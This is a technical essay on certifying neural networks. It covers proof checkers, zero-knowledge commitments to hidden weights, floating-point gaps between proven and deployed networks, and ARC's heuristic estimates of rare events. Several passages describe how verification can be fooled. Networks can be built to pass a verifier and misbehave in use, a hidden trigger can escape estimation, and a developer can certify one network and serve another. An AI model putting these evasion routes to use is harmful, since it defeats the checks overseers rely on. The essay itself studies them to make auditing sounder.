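This proof assumes that the programs examining the boxes are sound. It also applies to a model of the partitioning code that uses exact real numbers, while VERAPAK runs in Python with rounded ones. Rounding can make the end of one box differ slightly from the start of the next. To look for such mismatches, Davis and colleagues generate many valid test cases and check whether the Python code satisfies the conditions they proved for the model. These tests make errors less likely but can't rule them out.

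Some newer verifiers give only probabilistic guarantees. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, they too don't yet produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### What still has to be trusted

Even with a proof and a separate checker, a person who relies on the result has to trust:

- **The system that runs the checker.** A proof in Imandra or Dafny is only as reliable as that system, its compiler and the computer.
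- **Any solver that the checker uses.** Duong and colleagues' checker would accept a false proof if Gurobi wrongly reported that a leaf was impossible. They suggest comparing several solvers.
- **The checker's code, if nobody has fully verified it.** Duong and colleagues proved their algorithm correct on paper and tested the code with a tool that explores possible runs of the program, but only up to a limited depth.
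- **The translation of the network and the specification into inequalities.** Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no standard parser, so each team wrote its own, and the tools differed in subtle ways in what they accepted. A correct proof about a mistranslated property doesn't establish the intended one.

This still requires far less trust than 20,000 lines of optimised code would. The VNN-COMP organisers aim in the long term to require a proof for every claim that a property holds.

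### Certificates for secret weights

All these checks require access to the weights, which the leading AI developers keep private. Zero-knowledge proofs could get around this. They are a cryptographic technique for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. A developer could use one as follows:

1. Publish a commitment to the weights. This is a short string computed from the weights and a secret random number. It reveals nothing useful about the weights, and the developer can't feasibly find different weights that match it.
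2. Run the bound computation C on the weights and announce the result b.
3. Publish a cryptographic proof that the developer knows weights that match the commitment and for which C returns b.

Anyone can then check the cryptographic proof using the commitment, the code of C and the number b. The soundness argument Q contains no particular weights, so the developer can publish it in full. Together, Q and the cryptographic proof establish the bound for the committed network. The developer can also keep any hint that C uses secret, because C is sound whatever the hint contains.

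Random tests can check a long computation quickly. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, gives C. If each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the standard method takes a billion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random list r of 1,000 numbers and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes three million. If all arithmetic is modulo a prime p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p, which for a 20-digit prime is at most one in 10¹⁹. Zero-knowledge systems apply tests of this kind to numbers the checker can't see.

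These systems usually represent a computation as additions and multiplications of whole numbers modulo a prime, so the developer has to convert the weights to scaled whole numbers. Each comparison in a ReLU and each exponential in a softmax needs extra equations. Producing the cryptographic proof takes far more computation than running C, so it helps if C is short. For the same reason, a developer who has a proof tree would prove only that the checker accepts it, not how the verifier found it.

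Large language models have no informative bound over all inputs for a developer to prove this way, but the technique could make sampled tests more trustworthy. The developer would publish the commitment first, and an auditor would then draw random inputs. The developer would run the committed network on those inputs and prove that the reported answers came from it. The statistical bounds require that the network not be chosen for doing well on the sample, and committing first ensures this.

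A false statement has a tiny chance of passing the random tests in a zero-knowledge proof, and the security of a commitment usually depends on a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. The proof applies only to the committed weights, so a developer could commit to one network and serve another to its users.

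## Whether a certificate covers the network that actually runs

Even if a developer deploys exactly the weights named in a certificate, the proof may not apply to the network that runs. Most proofs assume exact real-number arithmetic, while a computer rounds after almost every operation. The rounding errors are usually tiny, but a proof about every input must also hold for inputs where a tiny error changes the answer.

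### Rounding and the order of operations

Double precision, a standard format for careful numerical work, stores 53 significant binary digits. It can represent 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2 exactly, but not 2⁵³ + 1, which lies halfway between them. The usual rule rounds it to 2⁵³. The value of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ therefore depends on the order of operations:

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0

(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

Single precision keeps only 24 binary digits, so the same thing happens at 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million. Changing the format can therefore change a result even if the operations run in the same order.

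A neuron may add up thousands of products in an order that depends on the hardware and the software library. Libraries also have several methods for computing the same layer, and each rounds differently. One file of weights therefore defines many slightly different functions.

### Soundness for the mathematical network and for the deployed one

At the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity distinguished two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output that exact arithmetic would give, and practically sound if they contain whatever output the deployed network computes.

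A verifier can have the first kind without the second. Interval arithmetic is theoretically sound if it rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Szász (2026), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, applies it to the sum of 2⁵³, 1 and 1:

| Order | Result in double precision | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 |

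A verifier that computes 2⁵³ + 1 + 1 by adding the two ones first proves that the sum is exactly 2⁵³ + 2, which is true of the real numbers. But a computer that starts with 2⁵³ and adds the ones one at a time in double precision gets 2⁵³, which is outside the verifier's interval.

Szász and his co-authors tested several well-known verifiers and found that none was practically sound. They could build networks that behaved differently outside the environment the verifier assumed, so a network could pass verification and then misbehave in use. Szász has since reported a verifier that allows for different orders of addition and bounds the errors these networks rely on. That work was still awaiting publication in February 2026.

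Researchers have known about the general problem for longer. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, studied MIPVerify, a verifier designed to settle every property exactly. They picked images that it reported as only just robust and searched for nearby images that the running network classified differently. They tested 64 images on each of five standard implementations of the same layers, and in 82 of the 320 cases they found an image that contradicted the verifier's result. One fast method for computing convolutions accounted for 32 of the 82.

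CROWN, which uses linear relaxation, made no false claims about the borderline handwritten digits because its bounds were too loose to certify any of them. Jia and Rinard did obtain false claims from CROWN when they were free to design the network, so loose bounds are not a reliable safeguard.

### Subtracting the rounding errors

Let b now be the number that a computer returns when it runs the bound computation C. Rounding can make b too high in two ways. Let ε be a bound on the rounding error in the certificate's own computation, and let ε′ be the most by which the deployed network's score can fall below that of the mathematical network. (Here ε is a rounding error, not the size of a region.) Then

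b − ε ≤ exact value of C ≤ score of the mathematical network ≤ score of the deployed network + ε′

The soundness argument Q provides only the middle inequality. Together the three give a valid bound for the deployed network:

score of the deployed network ≥ b − ε − ε′

For accuracy, the subtraction has to come before the counting. Even a tiny rounding error can make a right answer wrong if the margin is small enough, so C should count an input only if its certified margin is larger than ε + ε′. In the two-digit example, every certified sum passes its test by at least 0.5, so rounding errors of a millionth would leave the bound at 90%. For log-loss, the correction can be added directly to the final bound, because the loss changes by at most 2δ if no logit changes by more than δ.

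Gross and colleagues treat rounding as a separate component of the proof but did not work out the two error terms for their networks. Their certified accuracies are therefore not yet strictly proven for the networks they ran. The correction would probably be small, because those networks have only one layer.

A program can deal with ε in several ways. It can compute with exact fractions, which makes ε zero but can be very slow. It can round outward, so that the returned bound already allows for the error. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, do this on a graphics processor, because ordinary rounding makes a verifier's code differ from its theory. A program can also add up the rounding errors. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) does this for a linear relaxation in fixed-point numbers, which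 keep a set number of binary digits after the point. Rounding a number down to n such digits loses less than 2⁻ⁿ. The analysis assumes that no number becomes too large for the format.

The other term, ε′, is harder to bound because the bound has to hold for every input in the region and for the hardware and software people will use.

### Lipschitz certificates for rounded networks

The certifier in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* computes with exact fractions, so its ε is zero, but its proof assumes that the network uses real numbers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, asked whether the certifier's loose bounds leave enough room for the network's rounding errors.

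A certificate doesn't always cover the network that actually runs. On three ordinary image networks, Murray found false certificates, but only for radii of about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶. A search among ordinary 8-bit images found none at the usual radii, between 0.141 and 0.3. Murray then altered the networks to make their rounding errors far larger, which lowered their accuracy by less than two percentage points. At the usual radii, the search then found false certificates for 0.25%, 2.5% and 7.9% of the certified images in the three networks. The danger is small for a network trained in good faith, but the certifier can't distinguish such a network from one that somebody has tampered with.

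A larger Lipschitz constant would not help. Rounding can make a network's output jump by a fixed amount between two inputs, however close together they are, so the deployed network has no useful Lipschitz constant. Murray therefore keeps the constant K of the mathematical network and adds two error terms. An input x gets a certificate for radius r if, for every wrong answer,

margin computed at x − K·r − E₀ − E₁ > 0

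The mathematical network's margin at x is at least the deployed network's computed margin minus E₀. Moving to another input within distance r of x lowers the mathematical network's margin by at most K·r. At that input, the deployed network's margin is at most E₁ below the mathematical network's. E₀ and E₁ therefore together serve as ε′.

To calculate them, Murray starts with a single neuron. If it adds up n products wᵢxᵢ, the rounding error is at most

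((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) · Σ |wᵢxᵢ|

plus a minute amount for numbers close to zero. Here u is the largest relative error of one operation, which is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. The formula holds for any order of addition. Each layer stretches the error that it receives and adds its own, as in the crosscoder recipe described earlier, and Murray bounds the total layer by layer.

The table gives the share of test inputs that are both classified correctly and certified. All the networks run in single precision.

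| Data | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |
| HIGGS (particle collisions) | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |
| EMNIST (characters, 62 classes) | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| EMNIST (characters, 47 classes) | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% |

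The last column uses an extra run of the network in double precision. The difference between the two runs shows the actual size of the rounding error at x, and the double-precision run's error is small enough to bound tightly.

Allowing for rounding makes little difference except on CIFAR-10. Network size doesn't explain the exception, because the network with 62 classes has the same hidden layers and is little affected. The rounding bound grows with the length of the input vector, while the margin needed without rounding grows with the radius. An average CIFAR-10 input is 207 times as long as its radius, compared with 35 times for the characters.

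These networks have roughly 0.2 to 4.2 million weights. Preparing the Lipschitz constants takes between 6 seconds and about 3 minutes on a laptop, and each input then takes 2 to 16 milliseconds. With exact fractions, the preparation for CIFAR-10 took tens of hours. Murray has proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but has not proved that the Python program applies it correctly.

The method certifies nothing in half precision, a 16-bit format. In that format u is 2⁻¹¹, so the factor in the formula is about 3.5 for a neuron with 3,072 inputs, compared with 0.0002 in single precision. The possible error is then larger than the sum itself. This limit matters because large language models usually run in formats with 16 bits or fewer. Many chips multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits, and Murray expects an analysis of this practice to give useful bounds.

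### Proofs about the rounded arithmetic itself

A verifier can also model the rounded operations directly. Murray describes one from 2024, FMIPVerify, which uses integer programming (optimisation under linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers). It soundly covers floating-point execution, but its developers tested it only on 7 × 7 pixel images, with networks about a tenth the size of Murray's.

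*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) turns the network into a C program and gives it to tools for verifying ordinary software. The proof then covers the operations the program specifies, in the same order. The largest network has about 170,000 weights. According to Murray, the tools solve few of the problems.

Fixed-point networks avoid the problem of order. They compute with whole numbers, and a sum of whole numbers is the same in any order if nothing exceeds the format's range. The remaining rounding is also easy to describe exactly. For example, dividing a whole number p by 16 and rounding down gives the only whole number q for which

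16q ≤ p ≤ 16q + 15

An integer program can encode this condition exactly, so ε′ is zero. Mistry, Saha and Biswas model fixed-point networks bit for bit this way in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*. On most benchmarks, their encoding solved significantly more problems than earlier bit-level methods, and it took about a tenth of the time on problems that both could solve.

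Jia and Rinard suggested a way to get the same benefit on ordinary hardware. If every weight is a multiple of s and every value it multiplies is a multiple of t, then every exact sum is a multiple of s·t. As long as the hardware's error is always less than half of s·t, rounding the result to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum. However, coarser values can make proofs harder to find, as with the traffic sign networks in VNN-COMP.

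Another approach is to make the running network's arithmetic match the real-number arithmetic in the proof. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (Kushner, McCleeary and Brain, 2026) describes a method that computes each number from its most significant digits onwards and stops as soon as the next step is certain. A ReLU, for instance, depends mainly on whether its input is positive. In an 8-bit format, 92.3% of 8.92 million comparisons in one image network needed only the first block of digits. When two values were exactly equal, the computation needed up to 1,151 blocks. The method is slow in software, and the researchers are still designing a chip for it.

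### Numerical tolerance in VNN-COMP

The organisers of VNN-COMP have to decide which version of a network counts. Their 2026 rules allow a small tolerance only on a counterexample's output, and a counterexample that relies on this tolerance can't refute another tool's proof.

The organisers compute the outputs with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, on an ordinary processor. Anyone can therefore reproduce a decision, but the reference output is rounded. Suppose a property requires an output below 1, and the exact output for some input is 1.000001. If ONNX Runtime returns 0.999999, the counterexample is correct for the mathematical network, but the competition would not accept it as refuting a false proof. If the exact output were 0.999999 and ONNX Runtime returned 1.000001, the competition would accept the counterexample and penalise a tool whose proof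 is correct for the mathematical network.

Most entrants work with the mathematical network. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV all assume real arithmetic, both in the network and in their own computation. Ladner and colleagues call the new rule a compromise and acknowledge that no such rule can settle borderline cases independently of the software.

### Weights, quantisation and surrounding software

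A certificate should identify the exact weights it covers, for example by a cryptographic fingerprint of the file. Even if the file matches, the weights can change in memory. Kushner and colleagues point out that radiation or a deliberate attack can flip individual bits in a small device and degrade a network without any visible error. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) introduces a verifier that either proves that no such attack on a given network can succeed or finds all the vulnerable weights.

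Users of a remote service can't inspect its memory. *TAO* (2025) describes a protocol for checking that a provider ran the network it claims. Different machines round differently, so the protocol accepts results within a tolerance, which it sets from theoretical error bounds and measurements. If somebody disputes a result, the protocol narrows the disagreement to a single operation and checks only that. A provider could still deviate within the tolerance, so a certificate for such a service would need an ε′ that covers these deviations too.

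Developers often quantise a network after training, and the quantised network needs its own certificate or a proven limit on how far its outputs can differ from the original's. A good test score after quantisation is weak evidence that the original certificate still holds. In the image networks that Kushner and colleagues examined, quantisation errors were rare and hard to predict but could be serious. Such errors matter most for inputs near the boundary between two answers, where certificates leave the smallest margin.

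Pre-processing determines what a certified region means. The features in Murray's particle data, for example, are on a scale where 1 is one standard deviation in the training data, so a radius of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation. If the running system calculated the standard deviations from new data instead, the same measurement would reach the network as a different input. The certificate would still be true, but it would cover different measurements from the ones its users had in mind. (Changes in the inputs themselves are a separate problem.)

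The software that runs the network can also violate the proof's assumptions. Murray found that TensorFlow, a widely used library, replaces extremely small single-precision results with zero and has no supported setting to prevent this. The certificates in the table assume standard rounding, so Murray ran the networks with other software and worked out larger error terms for systems like TensorFlow.

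Language models now write some of this software. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) checks whether such programs for graphics processors perform the same single-precision operations as their specification. The check rejected one program because it rounded differently from its specification, and the language model then repaired it. Another program computes 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The proof shows that the program and the specification apply the same exponential function to the same number, but it does not establish how accurately the hardware computes that function. A certificate for a transformer, whose softmax uses exponentials, would need a separate bound on the error in computing them.

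## Why bounds loosen in larger networks, and heuristic estimates as an alternative

The informative certificates of average accuracy described so far are for tiny networks, and the verifiers that handle millions of weights prove properties of small input regions. In larger networks, exact verification can take exponentially many steps, and faster methods accumulate errors from one part of the network to the next.

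### Exact verification is NP-complete

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and NP-complete problems are the hardest in it. This problem is in NP because one run of the network is enough to check a violating input. It is as hard as any problem in NP because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle.

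Suppose that a, b and c are each 0 (false) or 1 (true), and the puzzle contains the condition "a or b or not c". The expression

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A network's inputs can also be fractions, so for each variable the network computes a − ReLU(2a − 1) as well. For a between 0 and 1, this is zero only if a is exactly 0 or 1. Now let the network output the number of conditions that hold and the sum of these extra terms. The property "the network never reports that all conditions hold while the sum is zero" is false exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that quickly settled every property of every ReLU network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and with it every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists think that no algorithm can do this.

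The theorem covers ReLU networks in general, so it doesn't establish how hard any particular one is to verify. For example, α,β-CROWN proved every property set for VGG16, the largest network in VNN-COMP. The theorem also applies only to exact answers. Interval propagation is fast on a network of any size, but its bounds may be too loose to use. Unless P = NP, no verifier can be fast, exact and fully general. A given trained network may still have a short proof, but this isn't guaranteed.

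A verifier that only runs the network, without reading its weights, is more limited. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that, in the worst case, such a verifier must run the network on every possible input, because any untested input could be the exception. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ ten-token inputs.

### Small errors that combine in the worst way

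Suppose a bound computation leaves out 10,000 small terms, each equal to either e or −e. If they all have the same sign, their sum has magnitude 10,000e. If their signs are independent, the typical magnitude is √10,000 · e = 100e, and the chance that all the signs agree is 2 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

A proof can't assume that positive and negative terms will probably cancel, because the fixed weights determine the signs and training may have arranged them in a pattern. The prover must compute the terms, find a reason why they cancel, or assume the worst case. Computing them takes the work that the proof was supposed to save. The worst case is larger than the typical case by a factor of the square root of the number of terms, which is 1,000 for a million terms. Larger networks therefore tend to have looser bounds, even if each part is as well understood as before.

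Multiplication makes the problem worse. In the Max-of-K networks, the attend table is a product of four smaller tables. Gross and colleagues tried replacing each smaller table with its rank-one piece and bounding the effect of the remainders. The remainders were all small, but the bound on their combined effect was orders of magnitude larger than the real effect, which made the accuracy bound trivial.

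A rough count shows how this happens. Multiplying the four leftovers together makes each entry of the result a sum of 32³ = 32,768 products. If every leftover entry has size e, the sum can reach 32,768e⁴, but with independent signs it would typically be about 181e⁴. The more successful proofs avoid most of this loss by taking a rank-one piece of the whole product, but that worked because the researchers knew something about that product. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, human-readable reason why errors don't build up across layers.

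Errors can also build up over the length of a text. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) varied a single token's embedding and measured the radius, the largest variation for which a verifier could still certify the network's prediction. When the verifier used intervals, the radius collapsed as the token got further away, in both of two standard designs, the GRU and the LSTM. With zonotopes, the radius for a token 1,024 places back was at least a tenth of the radius for an adjacent token on 24% of the LSTM's documents and on none of the GRU's.

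Intervals did not collapse on two designs in which each step only multiplies each number in the state by a non-negative factor and adds new input. In these designs, the largest possible value at one step leads to the largest possible value at the next, so the worst cases can occur together and the bound loses little precision. Whether the method's worst case can happen therefore matters more than the number of steps.

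### How far proofs reach on language models

Verifiers can already handle single layers of real language models. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to rewrite a layer's activity as a short list of readable features. The features are informative about the model only if the autoencoder can reconstruct the activity accurately from them. Ladner and Althoff therefore use a verifier to certify a bound δ on the difference between the real activity and its reconstruction.

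The bound should hold for paraphrases of a sentence, but verifiers can't yet track a region of inputs through the whole model. Researchers therefore run paraphrases through the model, record the activity at each layer, and take the smallest convex region that contains these points. For the first layer of GPT-2, the certified error is below 1, but paraphrasing changes the model's own activity by about as much. The certified error grows in later layers, partly because the bound is looser and partly because the real errors, which attacks can find, are also larger there.

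Certificates can cover the whole model if they don't have to be strictly proven. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* certified GPT-2 small's next token for 40% of texts, at a radius of 0.002, by estimating an error from samples and multiplying it by a safety factor of 2. A factor of 1.5 raised the share to 54%, but tests showed that some of those certificates were false. A factor chosen because it passes tests may still fail on an untested input.

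The table puts these results beside those from earlier sections.

| Model | Weights | Property | Inputs covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story-writing model | 33 million | average performance | a whole dataset | proven but vacuous |
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 124 million | an attention head keeps its top token | embeddings within 0.001 | proven in 70% of cases |
| GPT-2 small, one layer at a time | 124 million | autoencoder error is at most δ | region around recorded activity | proven for that layer |
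| GPT-2 small, all layers | 124 million | next token stays the same | embeddings within 0.002 | relies on sampled limits |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | replacement blocks behave like the originals | recorded inputs | relies on measurements |

None of these is both strictly proven and informative about a whole pretrained model. The radii are also small. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) compared radii with the distances between words for a toy classifier with its own word embeddings. A radius of 0.0001 was well below the average distance between a word and a misspelling with one letter missing, and a radius of 0.001 covered only the closest synonyms.

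### The case against proof

ARC helped fund the work on compact proofs, but it considers provable guarantees unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks. A proof has to account for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with the behavior in question. To show that these interactions don't matter, the prover has to show that they contain no harmful pattern, and proving that something has no pattern is generally hard.

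Mathematics has many examples. When ARC made this argument in 2024, nobody had proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, though hardly anyone doubted it. The reason for believing it is informal. We see no pattern in the digits that would favor any one of them, so our best guess is that all ten are equally common.

ARC wants to reason about networks in the same way. A heuristic estimate is the best guess on the assumption that there is no structure except what someone has pointed out. Interpretability researchers already reason this way informally. If one neuron detects curves and feeds a second curve detector, they conclude that the first helps the second detect curves, without proving that no other neuron cancels its effect.

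In the two-digit example from the beginning, the certificate counted all ten pairs with x + y = 9 as wrong, giving a bound of 90%. The network actually errs on such a pair only if 0.08 · (x − y) is above 0.5, which means x − y is above 6.25. If we guess that x − y is spread evenly between −9 and 9 instead of checking each pair, we estimate that about 15% of the ten pairs are wrong, which gives an accuracy of 98.5%. The true accuracy is 98%, so the estimate is much closer than the bound, but it exceeds the true accuracy, which a sound lower bound cannot do.

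ARC's Gabriel Wu wrote a heuristic estimate for the Max-of-K networks too. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them, and it comes much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds do.

### Surprise accounting

Without soundness, we need some other way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. ARC proposes to count how much coincidence remains. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads is worth one bit. The total for an explanation is

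surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behavior, given the explanation

The first part counts the network features we have to point out in the explanation, and the second counts what is still unexplained. They correspond to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound, but they have the same unit, so we can add them.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight true-or-false inputs. Both halves read the same eight inputs, and a final OR gate combines their results. The gates look random, yet the circuit outputs "true" for all 256 input combinations.

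| What the explanation points out | Explanation | Still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 bit | 106.25 bits | 107.25 bits |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 bits | 91.17 bits | 107.17 bits |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 bits | 0 bits | 23 bits |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 "true" outputs is as surprising as the result of a fair coin flip, which is 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs gives "true" three quarters of the time, so noticing the OR gate reduces the surprise to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, per output.

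At the eight inputs, one half has a NOT gate wherever the other has none, and after that their NOT gates are in the same positions. Stating this takes 15 bits, one for each pair of positions. It implies that the two halves tend to disagree, which raises the chance of a "true" output to 78.1%. This barely improves the total, but the last step depends on it. Stating that one half has an AND gate wherever the other has an OR gate takes 7 more bits. Together, these facts show that the second half is exactly the negation of the first, because "not (a and b)" is the same as "(not a) or (not b)". One of the two halves is therefore always true, so the output is always true.

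Surprise accounting can compare all of these explanations, even though the last is a proof and the two before it are not. It also allows for cases where there is nothing more to find. If a network has simply memorised a list of facts, the list itself may be the explanation with the lowest total. A circuit that computes a cryptographic hash function probably has no better explanation than that its output looks random.

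### Estimates from the weights compared with sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete test, which is whether its estimates beat random sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how they might. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, each has a probability of one in a million, and the structure of the network shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring it directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million.

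ARC conjectures that an estimator which uses the weights, together with a short explanation of their structure, can always do at least as well as sampling. ARC requires the estimator to be "mechanistic", which roughly means its estimates never rely on untested inputs resembling tested ones. Suppose the explanation suggests an average output of 0, and the estimator tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, because without a reason for the ones, the estimate for the other inputs stays at 0. This requirement protects against networks that behave well only when tested.

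By the end of 2025, ARC had methods that matched sampling on several problems with random components, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. The main result so far came in May 2026, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which consist only of weights and nonlinear steps such as ReLUs, without attention. The weights are random, as before training, and the inputs are Gaussian.

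A single neuron shows the idea. Suppose it computes ReLU(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ), where the inputs xᵢ are independent standard normal variables. The sum inside is then normal too, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = √(w₁² + … + wₙ²), and the average output is exactly

σ / √(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

We get this from the weights without running the neuron. An estimate from 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 1.5%.

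In the next layer, each neuron adds up many ReLU outputs, so its input is only approximately normal. The method therefore tracks the mean of each neuron and the covariances between neurons. It then adds higher-order statistics called cumulants, which describe how the distribution departs from a normal one. It updates these statistics at every layer and reads off the mean at the output. Tracking more cumulants takes more computation, but in wide random networks they matter less as their order increases, so the method can ignore most of them.

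In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions matched sampling's error using about a thousandth of the operations with two hidden layers, and between a hundredth and a tenth with four. With eight hidden layers, tracking the highest-order cumulants tested was worse than sampling. The researchers prove that for any fixed depth, and for demanding enough accuracy, the method beats sampling by a factor that grows in proportion to the width. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions instead of ReLUs.

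The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. Using as much computation as 5,695 sampling runs, the method estimated probabilities of about one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. That many sampling runs would almost always include no such event, giving an estimate of zero. An earlier ARC project found that methods that use the internals of small language models could also outperform plain sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs, according to *Low probability estimation* (2025), a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

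ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has optimised the code. The paper compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the estimate with each step of training. ARC expects this to be much harder, because training can make specific high-order cumulants important, and the estimator would need a way to identify which ones to track.

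### What can overturn an estimate

A heuristic estimate can be badly wrong if the search for structure misses something. In the example with three conditions, suppose that a single hidden trigger causes all of them and they never occur otherwise. The true probability is then one in a million, a trillion times the estimate, and measuring the conditions separately would not reveal the mistake. A certificate can't be wrong in this way, because proving the bound would require ruling out such a trigger.

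A false hint can loosen a certified bound but cannot make it invalid. ARC's estimator, by contrast, does not check the explanation it is given, so a false or incomplete one can move the estimate in either direction. *Competing with sampling* argues that this is acceptable if a known algorithm builds the explanation by tracking the network's training, because the estimates can then be proved accurate on average over training runs. But someone who receives only the finished weights and an explanation from a developer they don't trust would have no such assurance.

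Analysing a network may also require watching its training. Most cryptographers believe a program can be rewritten so that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of ARC's researchers, concludes that analysing a trained network whose weights had been disguised in this way would be hopeless in the worst case. It also says that ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial problem of using structure to improve an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

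Theory is still far from explaining real models. In January 2026 ARC's *AlgZoo* presented networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple algorithmic tasks, as a challenge for interpretability. The largest one the team believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights, according to 4o4-ai's *AlgZoo*, a summary of the release. Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that nobody can predict from the weights how often a current language model will solve simple mathematics problems. He thinks every behavior of a network very likely has an explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding it is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

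### Understanding more, or training for certifiability

Better interpretability may tighten bounds for some networks, as people who prefer proofs can argue. But that wouldn't address ARC's objection, which is about errors that cancel for no reason.

A more practical response is to train the network to be easier to certify. Ladner and Althoff retrained a GPT-2 autoencoder with the verifier's error bound as part of the training objective. The certified error fell by about 90%, and the autoencoder used 81% fewer features, which makes it easier to read. However, of the 20 strongest features for a sentence, only two or three provably remained among the strongest under paraphrase. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to GPT-2 itself, which they had not retrained. Its predicted next token changes for 21% of sentences when one word is replaced by a synonym.

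*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* applies the idea to a complete toy model. Training penalises the model if one step can enlarge a difference between two states. Over 1,000 steps, a difference that grows by 1% per step becomes about 21,000 times as large, while one that shrinks by 1% per step almost disappears. Across ten models trained with different penalties, the bounds widened sharply near the point where differences stop shrinking, and beyond that point the verifier could certify nothing at a radius of 0.001.

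However, a model in which all differences fade also loses information about earlier input. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* similarly objects that limiting a transformer's Lipschitz constant prevents attention from concentrating sharply on one token. The Max-of-K networks need this concentrated attention to pick the largest number.

A less drastic option is to remove the parts of the network that nobody can explain. For example, if a Max-of-K network kept only the rank-one piece of its attend table, its bound would have no error term for that table. But this works only if the explained part performs well by itself, and no one has yet explained enough of a language model to try it.

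### What AI-written proofs change

AI systems can now write formal proofs that a computer checks, including proofs about software. In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, the language model Opus-5-fast wrote 30 programs for graphics processors and proved that each one meets its specification. GPT-5-fast did this for only 18, largely because some of its programs did not meet their specifications. Each model had only one series of attempts, so this is not a careful comparison.

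For certificates, an AI system could take over much of the human work of studying each kind of network and working out a soundness argument. It could also try thousands of groupings and error bounds, and write the argument in a form that a proof assistant can check. Some bounds are probably loose only because nobody has spent enough time on them, and those should improve quickly.

The computation a proof requires is a separate problem. The classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest human proofs in mathematics, fills about 15,000 pages, or about 45 million characters at 3,000 characters a page. GPT-2 small alone has 124 million weights that a proof would have to account for. If the only proof of a property goes through every input, an AI system can write the program in minutes, but nobody can finish running it. A better prover can find a short proof that people have missed,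 but only if one exists, and failing to find one doesn't show that there is none.

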